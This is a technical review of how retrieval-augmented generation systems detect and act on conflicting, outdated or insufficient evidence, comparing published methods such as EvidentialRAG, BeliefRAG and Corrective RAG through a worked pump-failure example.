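A gate can use the dates to resolve the disagreement between the final report in passage C and the interim report in D, and choose C. Nothing in the text resolves the disagreement between C, which reports 9 failures, and the outside audit in E, which reports 15. A gate that detects this kind of disagreement can pick one figure, give the engineer both, or decline to answer. Researchers differ on which it should do.

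### Why the passages disagree

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the response should depend on why the sources disagree. It sorts sets of search results into five types and pairs each with the response a person would typically give.

| Type | Example | Expected response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the *Titanic* set sail? Pages give "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" | Answer plainly | 161 |
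| Complementary information | Who has the biggest airport? One airport is largest by area, another busiest by passengers | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? Pages argue both ways | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38 | Give the latest figure; mentioning older ones is optional | 62 |
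| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives the date of the last episode | Ignore the wrong page | 5 |

C and D are a clear case of outdated information. C and E are harder to classify. If one of them contains a miscount, the conflict is misinformation, which calls for ignoring the wrong source, but that requires knowing which one is wrong. If the auditor counted leaking pumps as failures and the manufacturer did not, both figures are correct and the information is complementary. The passages don't show which explanation is right, so the safest classification is conflicting research outcomes, which calls for reporting both figures.

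The dataset has 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators labelled every question separately and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. The researchers took the questions from collections known to produce conflicts, so the counts do not show how common each type of conflict is in ordinary searches. The dataset's five cases of misinformation are too few to measure how well a model handles it.

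Models were mediocre at recognising the type of conflict. The five that Cattan and colleagues tested were right on 53.1% to 65.3% of questions, while always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in October 2026 on 406 of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the original study. A longer reasoning setting lowered the newer model's score to 66.7%.

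Khatri and colleagues created more cases of misinformation by taking 96 questions without a conflict and changing the answer on one page for each to a plausible wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these sets of pages as misinformation and 28.1% as having no conflict.

### How much it helps to name the type

Cattan and colleagues then had models answer the questions with and without a named type. Another model judged whether each answer handled the disagreement in the expected way. These are averages over six model configurations:

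| What the generator received | Answers that responded as expected |
|---|---|
| No type | 64.5% |
| The list of types, to choose from while answering | 71.2% |
| A type that the model had predicted in a separate step | 73.5% |
| The annotators' type | 88.7% |

The true type therefore improved the score by 24 points and a predicted type by 9. (The researchers put the gain from choosing while answering at 5.5 points, although their published scores average to 6.8.)

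Most of the improvement came from questions where opinions differ. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, telling the model the true type of conflict raised the score on those questions from 36.2% to 87.9%, because without it the model often gave only one viewpoint or clearly favoured one. On outdated information and misinformation, where the model has to pick the right answer, the score rose only from 74.2% to 80.3%. Naming the type changed how answers presented a disagreement, but the share of answers that contained the correct fact hardly changed under any of the prompts.

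The benefit of predicting the conflict type is also uncertain. In the retest by Khatri and colleagues, predicted types raised the share of expected responses by 3.7 points and true types raised it by 7.4. When a different model judged the same answers, the gain from true types was 5.7 points and the gain from predicted types disappeared. Neither judge was given the search results. Identifying why passages disagree seems worthwhile, but a gate's predictions may be wrong too often to help.

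### Three policies and where each fails

The two conflicts in the pump example call for opposite treatment.

| Policy | C and D | C and E |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one figure | "3.6%", which is right | "3.6%" or "6%", which is a guess |
| Report both | "2% or 3.6%", which makes a settled matter look open | "3.6% in the final report, 6% in an outside audit", which is accurate |
| Decline | Withholds a known answer | Hides the fact that two counts exist |

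The argument for choosing between conflicting values is that the engineer asked for a number and should get one whenever there are good grounds for it. The usual grounds are the sources' dates, their quality and which value most of them give.

Choosing the later date works for C and D because both count failures in the same trial at different stages. It fails when the newer document contains no newer data. A sales brochure printed next year that copied the interim figure of 2% would be the newest document and still be wrong. Khatri and colleagues also found that models make little use of publication dates when they classify conflicts. Removing every date made no significant difference to any of the 12 models tested this way. The models seem to identify outdated pages by their wording, such as "former" or "as of". They only had to name the type of conflict, so the test doesn't show how models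 choose between two figures. But it suggests that the word "interim" in passage D is more useful to a verifier than the date at the top.

Source quality might favour E, since an outside auditor has less reason to undercount failures. But it might favour C if the manufacturer's engineers examined every pump and the auditor worked from records. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of equally plausible invented facts from invented sources. The models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. The researchers do not recommend this order as a rule, because no ranking is right in every context. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, whereas a gate that always ranked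 newspapers above individuals would have chosen *Pravda*.

Agreement among most sources is good evidence when the sources are independent. But in a test by Schuster and colleagues, models responded mostly to how often a text appeared, and the number of sources behind it made little difference. The test set one government source against two social media accounts that agreed with each other. All 13 models favoured the social media version when each account had its own copy of the same table of facts, and also when a single account's table appeared twice. When the two accounts shared one copy of the table, the models went back to favouring the government source.

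A prompt that told the models to disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not by enough. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it to consider credibility cut the effect by up to 79.2%. Deleting duplicates would also have worked in this experiment because the copies were identical, but a press release that repeats the count in C would probably word it differently.

Reporting both figures leaves the judgement to the engineer, who may know what the auditor counts as a failure. But reporting both fails when one of the answers is known to be wrong. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, a model was asked how many people had been on the International Space Station, and it answered 258 as of May 2022, adding that other sources put the number above 260. Another page gave 279 as of March 2024. When asked about *Prison Break*, a model gave both the correct premiere date and the wrong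 release date, so a reader could not tell which to believe.

Some systems both choose an answer and report the conflict. The system by Wang and colleagues, whose two-stage detector came up earlier, answers from the most credible source and adds a note on the conflict and a statement of confidence. This suits C and D well, but for C and E the system would still have to put one figure first without a good reason.

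Declining to answer makes sense when a wrong figure would do more harm than a missing one, for instance if the answer goes straight into a safety certificate. But if the engineer only wants to know whether the pumps meet a contract that allows 10% to fail, both counts are below the limit and a refusal withholds a useful answer. If the limit is 5%, the two counts lead to opposite answers, and the engineer needs to know that they disagree. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for company RAG systems, gives credit for conflict recognition only when the reply describes the contradiction, not when it just says the information is insufficient.

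Models also don't often decline to answer without being told to. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, even though nothing in the text favoured either of the conflicting facts.

The failures suggest that the gate should choose one answer only if it can quote something in the passages that explains the disagreement, such as a date or a difference in scope. Otherwise it should report both answers with their sources, and decline to answer only if the user cannot use two answers. This rule depends on the model leaving the conflict unresolved when it finds no such explanation.

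### Judges that pick a side anyway

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether models do this. Xu accepts that time, scope or source quality can justify choosing a side, and looks at claims labelled "conflicting" in AVeriTeC, the fact-checking dataset described earlier. The sample of 285 claims included 150 labelled conflicting, 35 labelled as lacking enough evidence, and 100 labelled supported or refuted. The judges received the evidence annotators had collected, so a failed search could not explain the judges' errors.

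The judges often chose a side even though the prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label. The prompt described four situations in which to use the label, included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three examples, all conflicting.

| Judge | Chose a side on conflicting claims | Chose a side on insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three models, by majority | 18.7% (28 of 150) | 17.1% (6 of 35) |
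| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |

With a neutral prompt that only named the four labels and briefly explained each, the single judges chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. The stronger prompt reduced this rate without producing more false reports of conflict. Mistral Small 4's low rate is less impressive because it also labelled 18% of the one-sided claims as conflicting.

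The judges also decided for or against claims when evidence was missing, so Xu concludes that they generally avoid labels that leave a claim undecided. Another search may supply missing evidence, but a judge that overrides a conflict already has the evidence on both sides. Xu rightly infers that more searching cannot correct the judge's mistake, though it might still resolve the conflict itself, for example by finding the auditor's definition of a failure.

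To test whether the judges had detected the conflicts, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence in a fresh context, without its earlier verdict. The judge had to say whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and quote each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides in 29 of the 44 claims with conflicting evidence on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they reported two sides 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. Xu excluded the other two judges because, when asked this question, they missed many conflicts they had reported earlier.

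Asking the models directly whether the evidence is two-sided draws their attention to the conflict, so the result doesn't prove that they had recognised it while reaching their verdicts. Another of Xu's experiments gives stronger evidence that models can notice a conflict and still choose a side. The models listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict with the list available to them. In about two thirds of the cases where GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 still chose a side on a conflicting claim, its own list included evidence for the other side.

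### What the remedies left

The largest improvement came from letting the panel label a claim "conflicting". Without that label, the panel chose a side on 88.7% of the conflicting claims. Xu then tried several additions to the panel that had the label.

| Addition to the panel | Chose a side on conflicting claims | One-sided claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 78% |
| Accept a side only if average confidence is at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
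| Accept a side only if no judge votes "conflicting" | 10.0% | 67% |
| Let another model veto a side if the evidence on any part of the claim is mixed | 10.0% | 65% |
| Combine the veto with the confidence threshold | 6.0% | 56% |

Every addition also blocked correct verdicts. Confidence was a weak filter because the panel's average confidence was almost as high when it wrongly chose a side (0.902) as when it chose correctly (0.933). Majority voting caused some of the errors. In 13 of the 27 cases with a complete set of votes, one of the three judges had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it.

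Listing the evidence first helped three of the four single judges. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate on conflicting claims fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, a reduction of 17 errors, but the model also labeled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. The error rate for gpt-oss-120b fell from 48.3% to 38.9% with no increase in false reports of conflict.

All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, which can be disputed. For example, one claim is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96. The dataset's label is "conflicting", but a reader could reasonably agree with the panel, because the two parts of the evidence concern different people.

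Xu began an independent check of the labels but did not complete it. Two reviewers labelled the same 20 claims and agreed on 10. One thought three claims should stay unresolved, and the other thought two different ones should. In a separate reading, nine of the 20 claims were too vague to be true or false, often because they gave no date or used a word like "unfair". Some of the verdicts counted as errors are therefore probably defensible. Even so, the experiments with fresh contexts and evidence lists show that models can identify opposing evidence and still give a one-sided verdict.

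On a second test set, the four judges chose a side on 24% to 38% of conflicting claims. Xu built these conflicts by joining Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit. Some are probably updates like C and D, for which choosing the later version would be correct.

### EvidentialRAG: turning conflict into uncertainty

Instead of asking a model whether to take a side, a system can calculate it. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, published such a method in July 2026. An evaluator model reads each passage, extracts the answer it supports and scores the strength of that support. The system merges different wordings of the same answer. If there are M candidate answers and passage i has a support score eᵢⱼ for answer j, then

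bᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ / Sᵢ and uᵢ = M / Sᵢ, where Sᵢ = M + Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

Here bᵢⱼ is the weight that the passage puts on answer j, and uᵢ is the weight it leaves uncommitted. An irrelevant passage leaves nearly all its weight uncommitted. To combine two passages, the system multiplies their weights. The products for pairs of different answers add up to K, the amount of conflict, and the new uncommitted weight is

U = u₁u₂ + λK

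The setting λ, 0.6 by default, controls how much of the conflict becomes uncertainty. The candidate answers share the rest in proportion to the support that does not conflict. The system adds further passages one at a time, then answers directly if the uncertainty U is below 0.35, describes the disagreement if U is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer if U is higher.

Suppose C and E each put a weight of 0.8 on their own figure and leave 0.2 uncommitted. Then K = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and U = 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42, so the system reports both figures. Dempster's rule, the classical rule for combining evidence, discards K and scales up the remaining weights. It would give U = 0.11, and the system would answer directly even though the two figures have equal weight.

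The method treats every passage as equally reliable, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. It also has no way to tell that one passage copied another. Adding a brochure that repeats the count in C, with the same weights as C, gives these results:

| Passages, in the order combined | Weight on 3.6% | Weight on 6% | U | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, E | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | report both |
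| C, E, brochure | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.22 | answer "3.6%" |
| C, brochure, E | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.47 | report both |

The brochure makes the system drop the audit's figure when the three passages are in one order, but the system reports the conflict when they are in the other. An operator using this method would need to remove copies first and check whether the order of the passages changes what the system does.

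Hossain and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3 models from 2024, on CRAG benchmark questions whose evidence was ambiguous or contradictory. They compared it with plain RAG and Yan and colleagues' corrective system.

| System | Responses with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Conflicts described without committing to one answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
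| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

The researchers deny that the improvement comes merely from refusing more often, and point to a factuality score that rose from 38.5 to 47.1. Refusals still explain much of the drop in faulty responses. Assuming no refusal contained a faulty claim, about 57% of EvidentialRAG's other responses did, compared with 60% for Corrective RAG. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions without deliberate conflicts, EvidentialRAG declined 5.2% of the time and Corrective RAG 12.5%, with similar accuracy, so EvidentialRAG did not refuse indiscriminately.

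The ablation removed one component at a time. Removing the conflict-preserving combination raised the share of faulty responses from 34.8% to 47.2%, and removing the choice between three actions raised it to 54.1%. Removing the evaluator left plain RAG. The value of λ mattered little between 0.6 and 1: the share was 34.8% at 0.6 and 35.2% at 1.

Raising the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80, which makes the system more likely to answer, reduced refusals to 28.4% and faulty responses to 32.1%. Lowering them to 0.20 and 0.50 increased both. This is puzzling because a more cautious setting should produce fewer faulty responses, and the researchers do not explain it. The default thresholds are therefore a doubtful choice for another system.

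### CARE-RAG: a written conflict report

CARE-RAG, from *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025), gives the generator a description of the conflict and leaves the decision to it. The system works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question several times from stored knowledge, each time looking for a different view.
2. It condenses the retrieved passages to the relevant facts.
3. A model with 3 billion parameters compares the stored knowledge with the condensed passages, decides whether they conflict and explains why.
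4. The generator receives all of this and tries to reconcile the differences. If it cannot, its instructions encourage it to express uncertainty.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, plain RAG reached 40.3% exact-match accuracy and CARE-RAG reached 63.9%. Without the conflict report, CARE-RAG still scored 60.3%, so most of the gain came from the other steps. Across three datasets and two models, removing the report lowered scores by 0.6 to 3.7 points. The experiment that supposedly removed only the condensing step has the same scores as using no retrieval, so it doesn't show what condensing contributes.

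The researchers had also corrected outdated or mismatched reference answers before the test, including 240 in a sample of 1,000 from Natural Questions. All the systems were scored against the same corrected answers, so their scores can be compared with each other but not with those from studies that used the original answers. Exact-match accuracy also doesn't measure whether a system told the user about a disagreement.

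For the pump manufacturer, the bigger problem is that the system's conflict check compares the passages with the model's stored knowledge, and no public model has stored knowledge of the Model K trial. The conflict here is between two passages, C and E, and if the condensing step keeps only one of their counts, the conflict report will not show it.

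## Turning the verdict into an action: pass, retry, refresh or abstain

A missing fact, an outdated document and an unexplained conflict call for different actions. Most of these actions bring in new passages that the verifier must also check, so the gate runs as a loop. The loop needs a limit on the number of rounds because some questions have no answer in the documents.

### The control loop

```
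evidence = search(question)
for round = 1 to limit:
    verdict, detail = judge(question, evidence)
    if verdict is "sufficient":  return answer(evidence)            # pass
    if round == limit:           leave the loop
    if verdict is "missing":     add search(query naming detail)    # retry
    if verdict is "outdated":    replace detail with new version    # refresh
    if verdict is "conflict":    add search(reasons for detail)     # retry
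if verdict is "conflict":        return both answers, with sources  # disclose
otherwise:                       return "not enough evidence"       # abstain
```

Here "detail" is the missing fact, the outdated document or the disputed point. "Sufficient" has to mean that the evidence is also current and free of unresolved conflict.

Published systems use other names for these actions, and few have all of them. The table compares Corrective RAG (Yan et al., 2024), LLatrieval (Li et al., 2023) and a September 2026 system described in *BeliefRAG* (Pu, 2026).

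| Verdict | Action | Corrective RAG | LLatrieval | BeliefRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | pass | Correct | Yes | Answer |
| Required fact missing | retry, with a query that names the fact | Incorrect, Ambiguous | No, then an update | Retrieve, Rewrite |
| Outdated or cached evidence | refresh | none | none | none |
| Unresolved conflict | look for an explanation, then disclose | none | none | Verify |
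| Still insufficient, budget spent | abstain | answers anyway | answers anyway | Abstain, or Stop |

Some of these names are misleading. "Correct" only means that at least one document scored as relevant. "Verify" removes doubtful passages and triggers a search for replacements, but does not tell the user about a conflict. "Stop" ends the search and gives the best answer available, so only "Abstain" declines to answer.

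### The pump question in three rounds

Suppose the limit is three rounds and the first search returns only A and B.

| Round | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | Missing: how many pumps were in the 2025 field trial, and how many failed | Retry with "Model K 2025 field trial, pumps tested, pumps failed" |
| 2 | A, B, D | Outdated: D counts failures while the trial was still running | Refresh from the trial's folder, which replaces D with C and adds E |
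| 3 | A, B, C, E | Conflict: 9 failures or 15, with no explanation | No rounds left, so report both figures with their sources |

With a fourth round, the system could search for the auditor's definition of a failure. If the folder had contained no final report, the third verdict would still have been "outdated" and the system would have abstained. Ideally, it would also have told the engineer that only an interim count exists.

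### Two early loops: Corrective RAG and LLatrieval

Corrective RAG goes through the loop once. Its evaluator, a language model with only 0.77 billion parameters, gives each document a relevance score from −1 to 1. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the action is "Correct" if at least one document scores above 0.59, "Incorrect" if every document scores below −0.99, and "Ambiguous" otherwise.

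If the verdict is "Correct", the system keeps the documents but cuts them into strips of a few sentences and drops the irrelevant ones. If it is "Incorrect", the system discards the documents and searches the web, using keywords that ChatGPT writes from the question. If it is "Ambiguous", the system uses both the remaining strips and web results. It filters the web results for relevance but doesn't check whether they are sufficient to answer the question.

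With a Llama 2 model from 2023 as the generator, accuracy on PopQA rose from 50.5% with plain RAG to 54.9%. Trimming the documents seems to have mattered more than choosing the action. Removing the trimming lowered accuracy to 49.8%, slightly below plain RAG, while removing any one of the three actions lowered it by only 0.5 to 1.7 points.

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran the same evaluator with a different small generator and got 54.4%. These are the results for each action, without any web search:

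| Action triggered | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 754 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% |

The evaluator was therefore good at finding the questions that needed help, but a Wikipedia search raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions only to 23.0%. The overall accuracy reported with that search is lower, at 53.2%.

In the reproduction, where relevance determined the action, the evaluator returned "Correct" for most questions about a person's religion, yet the system got only 5.0% of those questions right. Yalavarthi attributes this to passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. The evaluator returned "Ambiguous" for 88.3% of science questions. An analysis of nine examples suggests that it mainly matches names, which science questions often lack.

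LLatrieval can repeat the search with a better query. After each search, a language model selects the five most useful documents and judges whether they can support an answer. If they cannot, it writes a new query for the missing information. Li and colleagues give the example of asking who is tallest out of Trump, Biden and Obama. The documents give only Biden's and Obama's heights, so the model searches for Trump's. If the evidence is still insufficient after four rounds, the system answers from what it has.

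The tests used GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. On QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, 827 of 1,000 questions passed the first check. Their answers had an F1 of 25.8, compared with 10.1 for the 173 that failed, so the verdict predicted answer quality. One update raised the score of the failed questions to 17.7. The gain was smaller on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, where the share of the correct short answers found rose from 41.0% to 44.3%.

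Li and colleagues also replaced the verifier with a check for whether the reference answers appeared in the documents. This barely changed answer quality on either dataset, although the system looked through many more documents. A better verifier would probably have added little here, because the search often failed to find what was missing.

The next query can be a question or an invented passage that would fill the gap, such as a sentence stating Trump's height. Invented passages did slightly better on QAMPARI (24.3 against 23.6), but they contain a guess. For the pump question, the model might invent "2% of Model K pumps failed in the 2025 field trial", and a similarity search would then rank B and D above C.

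### How BeliefRAG chooses an action

BeliefRAG estimates the state of the evidence and updates the estimate after each action. It starts from seven diagnostics, each between 0 and 1. A verifier returns four of them and a list of passages to drop in one call, and the system calculates the other three.

| Diagnostic | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, R | search scores of the latest passages, with higher scores weighted more | calculated |
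| Support, S | how fully the evidence supports a complete answer | verifier |
| Conflict, C | the strongest contradiction between passages, or between a passage and the draft | verifier |
| Uncertainty, U | how unsure a careful reader would remain | verifier |
| Gap, G | the share of required facts that the evidence does not support | verifier |
| Novelty, N | how far the latest passages differ from those already kept | calculated |
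| Cost, K | the share of the token budget already used | calculated |

The system turns the diagnostics into six "beliefs": sufficiency, reliability, conflict, uncertainty, gap and cost. Cost carries over unchanged. For the others, the system first makes a new estimate from the diagnostics x and then blends it with the previous belief:

b̂ = σ(α + w·x)

bₜ = σ((1 − λ)·logit(bₜ₋₁) + λ·logit(b̂))

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and logit is its inverse. The weights w set how much each diagnostic counts, α is a constant, and λ is the weight on the new estimate. The blending stops one odd verdict from changing the belief completely.

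For sufficiency, the default weights give

α + w·x = −1.6 + 2.6S + 1.2R − 2.2G − 1.0U − 0.6C

with λ = 0.6 and a starting belief of 0.35. Suppose the first search returns A and B and the diagnostics are R = 0.6, S = 0.2, G = 0.8, U = 0.8 and C = 0. The new estimate is 0.05, and blending it with the starting belief gives 0.12.

The controller then goes through a fixed list of checks.

| Check, in order | Default condition | Action |
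|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence conflict or look unreliable? | conflict at least 0.50, or reliability below 0.30 | Verify: drop flagged passages, rewrite the query, search again |
| Can the generator answer now? | p(answer) at least 0.50 | Answer |
| Is another search worthwhile? | p(flip) at least 0.10, with budget left | Retrieve, or Rewrite first if novelty is below 0.20 |
| None of these | | Stop or Abstain |

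The quantity p(flip) is the estimated chance that one more search will make an unanswerable question answerable:

p(flip) = σ(α + w₁r + w₂N + w₃b)

where r is the number of searches so far, N is novelty and b is the sufficiency belief. If the system has no fitted weights, it uses fixed values: 0.59 before the first search, 0.073 after one, and 0.05 after that. Only the first value reaches 0.10, so with these settings a second search happens only as part of a correction.

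The answer check uses p(answer), not the sufficiency belief. Pu fitted this separate score on 300 HotpotQA questions to predict whether the generator would answer correctly. The generator is prompted to give its best guess when the documents lack the answer, so p(answer) can also reflect the generator's stored knowledge.

This makes the check lenient. With the published weights, p(answer) stays between about 0.41 and 0.79 whatever the diagnostics are. For A and B, with the diagnostics above plus N = 1 and K = 0.2, it is 0.51. The system would therefore answer the engineer's question even though its sufficiency belief was 0.12, unless the verifier had flagged A or B for removal.

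The same thing happens in Pu's worked example. The question is which English group had a drummer who was signed by the record label Private Music. The first search returned five passages, and the system kept the only useful one, which named Ringo Starr. A second search for Starr's group returned three irrelevant passages. The system then answered "The Beatles" with p(answer) at 0.53 and a gap of about 0.60. The answer is correct, but no passage connected Starr with the Beatles.

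### What the tests of BeliefRAG found

Pu compared BeliefRAG with eight other methods on 100 questions from each of six datasets, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. Methods that searched could do so up to three times. F1 here measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

| Method | Mean F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 0.514 | 2,820 |
| Corrective RAG's method | 0.553 | 4,970 |
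| Fixed repeated search | 0.555 | 6,350 |
| BeliefRAG | 0.572 | 3,890 |

The 39% reduction in tokens compared with fixed repeated search is a firmer result than the 0.017 gain in F1, which could be chance with so few questions. Fixed repeated search also did better on two of the six datasets. With a second model, Qwen3-32B, the F1 gap was wider (0.552 against 0.523), with 35% fewer tokens.

On questions that need several facts, the full system was right 68.0% of the time. Accuracy was 63.0% without any correction of weak evidence, and the same when the system dropped weak passages but did not search for replacements. So finding weak passages did not improve accuracy by itself, which fits the results from Corrective RAG's evaluator.

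The answer score was useful for deciding when to stop searching. When Pu swapped answer scores between comparable cases, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 65.0% and the average number of searches rose from 1.48 to 1.81.

A fixed threshold only works if a given score means the same thing on every dataset. Calibration reduced the largest difference in typical answerability score between datasets from 0.352 to 0.048. Some of this reduction occurs simply because the calibrated scores span such a narrow range.

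Even after calibration, the score was worse at separating answerable cases from unanswerable ones when the source changed. Pu found that it ranked an answerable case above an unanswerable one 77.5% of the time on Wikipedia passages and 65.1% of the time on web snippets, where chance is 50%. Moving the threshold cannot fix this because it doesn't change the ranking. An operator would have to refit the score on their own documents, and perhaps change what it measures.

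Pu also replaced 80% of the passages with irrelevant ones, and BeliefRAG was still right 87% of the time, compared with 80% to 82% for three other methods. Adding false passages did more damage. BeliefRAG then gave the false answer on 25% of questions and the true one on only 30%, while the other methods gave the false answer on 35% to 41%. The conflict check fired in 72% of the cases with false evidence, so BeliefRAG detected a conflict much more often than it gave the true answer.

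### Stop when the evidence is enough, or spend the budget?

*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (October 2026) takes the opposite approach to BeliefRAG. Its method, Budgeted Flat Reconstruction, searches until it has used up a fixed budget, which by default is three rounds, six searches and 30 new records. It doesn't try to recognise sufficient evidence, because measuring sufficiency properly requires a reference answer or labelled evidence, and a live system has neither.

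In one example, an assistant must use its memory of past conversations to work out how many days a remote shutter release took to arrive. The user mentioned the order on 5 February and the arrival on 10 February, in different conversations. A similarity search found the order along with other conversations about photography, but missed the arrival.

The method first lists what the question requires and selects records that cover it. It then adds new records from further down the text search results and by looking up people and conversations already mentioned. On 500 questions from LongMemEval-S, it answered 82.2% correctly, compared with 72.4% for the best of four other memory systems. The selection step alone scored 70.4%, so the gain came from the further searching.

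The first further search produced most of the gain in accuracy. On 200 questions from another dataset, LoCoMo, accuracy was 53.5% with no further search, 67.5% after one and 72.0% after nine. A variant that could choose its searches and stop early found at least one labelled record for 73.0% of the questions, compared with 73.5% for the fixed schedule.

That comparison is weak evidence against stopping early, because it did not count the searches saved, and equal coverage with fewer searches would be an improvement. The paper's conclusion also cites human checks as showing that live estimates of sufficiency are unreliable, but its appendix reports no human labels of sufficiency.

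*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) provides better evidence from a search agent, Search-R1, tested on HotpotQA. Across 200 questions, the agent made 523 searches, 27.3% of them when it could already have answered correctly. On ten questions, searching further turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A perfect stopping rule would have removed a quarter of the searches without losing any correct answers.

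Luo then trained a small model to decide when to stop searching by judging sufficiency and listing the gaps. On 800 new questions, it removed 3.7% of the searches, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. Of its 69 early stops, 27 came before the correct answer was available. Luo had set the threshold so that at least 90% of "stop" verdicts would be right, but had based it on just 11 verdicts. On the new questions, 62% of "stop" verdicts were right.

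So there is plenty to save, but this verifier could not identify it reliably. In an earlier test, training a model to list what was missing did help. It made 24 wrong decisions to stop, compared with 99 for a model trained to answer only yes or no.

Each retry also increases the chance that the verifier will accept insufficient evidence. If it wrongly accepts such evidence 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in three rounds is 27% (1 − 0.9³). The search ends at the first false pass, so no later round can correct it.

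This suggests a compromise that treats when to stop searching and whether to answer as separate problems. The system would search up to a small fixed budget, then judge the evidence once. None of these papers tested this, but it would avoid most early stops while keeping the ability to abstain. Budgeted Flat Reconstruction lacks that ability because it passes whatever it has found to the generator when the budget runs out.

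Other stopping rules use different signals:

- *TASR* (2026) stops when the model gives the same answer twice in a row and its calibrated confidence margin is above 0.25. It needs no trained stopping model, but B followed by D would satisfy the first condition, since both give 2%.
- *HALT* (2026) compares the evidence with a claim it expects at each step of a chain, so one strong fact cannot stand in for a missing step.
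- Park, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Stop-RAG*, train a model to estimate whether continuing is worth it. On questions that need several steps, it beat both a fixed number of rounds and a prompted decision to stop.
- *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) has a separate check for failure, which ends the search when more of it is unlikely to help.

### Searches that repeat themselves

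A retry is only useful if it returns something new. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of a search agent that received ten documents per search. All ten were new on the first search, but the average fell to 7.6 on the second, 6.6 on the third and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. The agent reworded its queries, but they stayed close in meaning, so they returned many of the same documents.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), agents that more often sent nearly identical queries in a row tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.83. The weakest agent searched the most, with 31.8 search turns per question. This doesn't show that preventing repeats would improve the answers, because there were only six agents and a weak model may repeat itself and answer badly for the same underlying reason.

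Simple guards against repeated or endless searching are easy to add, though. The system in *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition* (2026) keeps a list of past queries, directs each new query at a stated gap, and stops after at most five rounds. *A-RAG* (2026) records which passages the model has already read. BeliefRAG keeps a record of the passages it dropped, so that a later search cannot bring them back unnoticed. In medicine, *VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) lets the verifier write a query for the missing evidence but allows at most three rounds.

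A guard that excludes documents by name could block a refresh, because the new version of a report may have the same name as the old one. The guard should also record the version.

### Refreshing outdated evidence

Evidence can be out of date either because the system holds an old copy of a page that has since changed, or because it holds an accurate copy of a document that a newer one has replaced, as C replaced D.

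For the first problem, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, estimate how likely it is that a stored result has changed. Their system, FreshCache, stores finished answers, lists of search results and the text of pages. The estimated probability that an item of age t is stale is

P = 1 − 2^(−mt/h)

where h is the half-life for that type of question, and m is 1.5 for answers, 1.2 for lists and 1 for page text. The system reuses an answer only if P is at most 0.10. The limit is 0.20 for lists and 0.35 for page text, which the generator will read again anyway. These settings imply the following maximum ages:

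| Type of question | Half-life | Answer | List of results | Page text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days | 5.9 days | 13.7 days |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 1.6 days | 4.3 days | 9.9 days |
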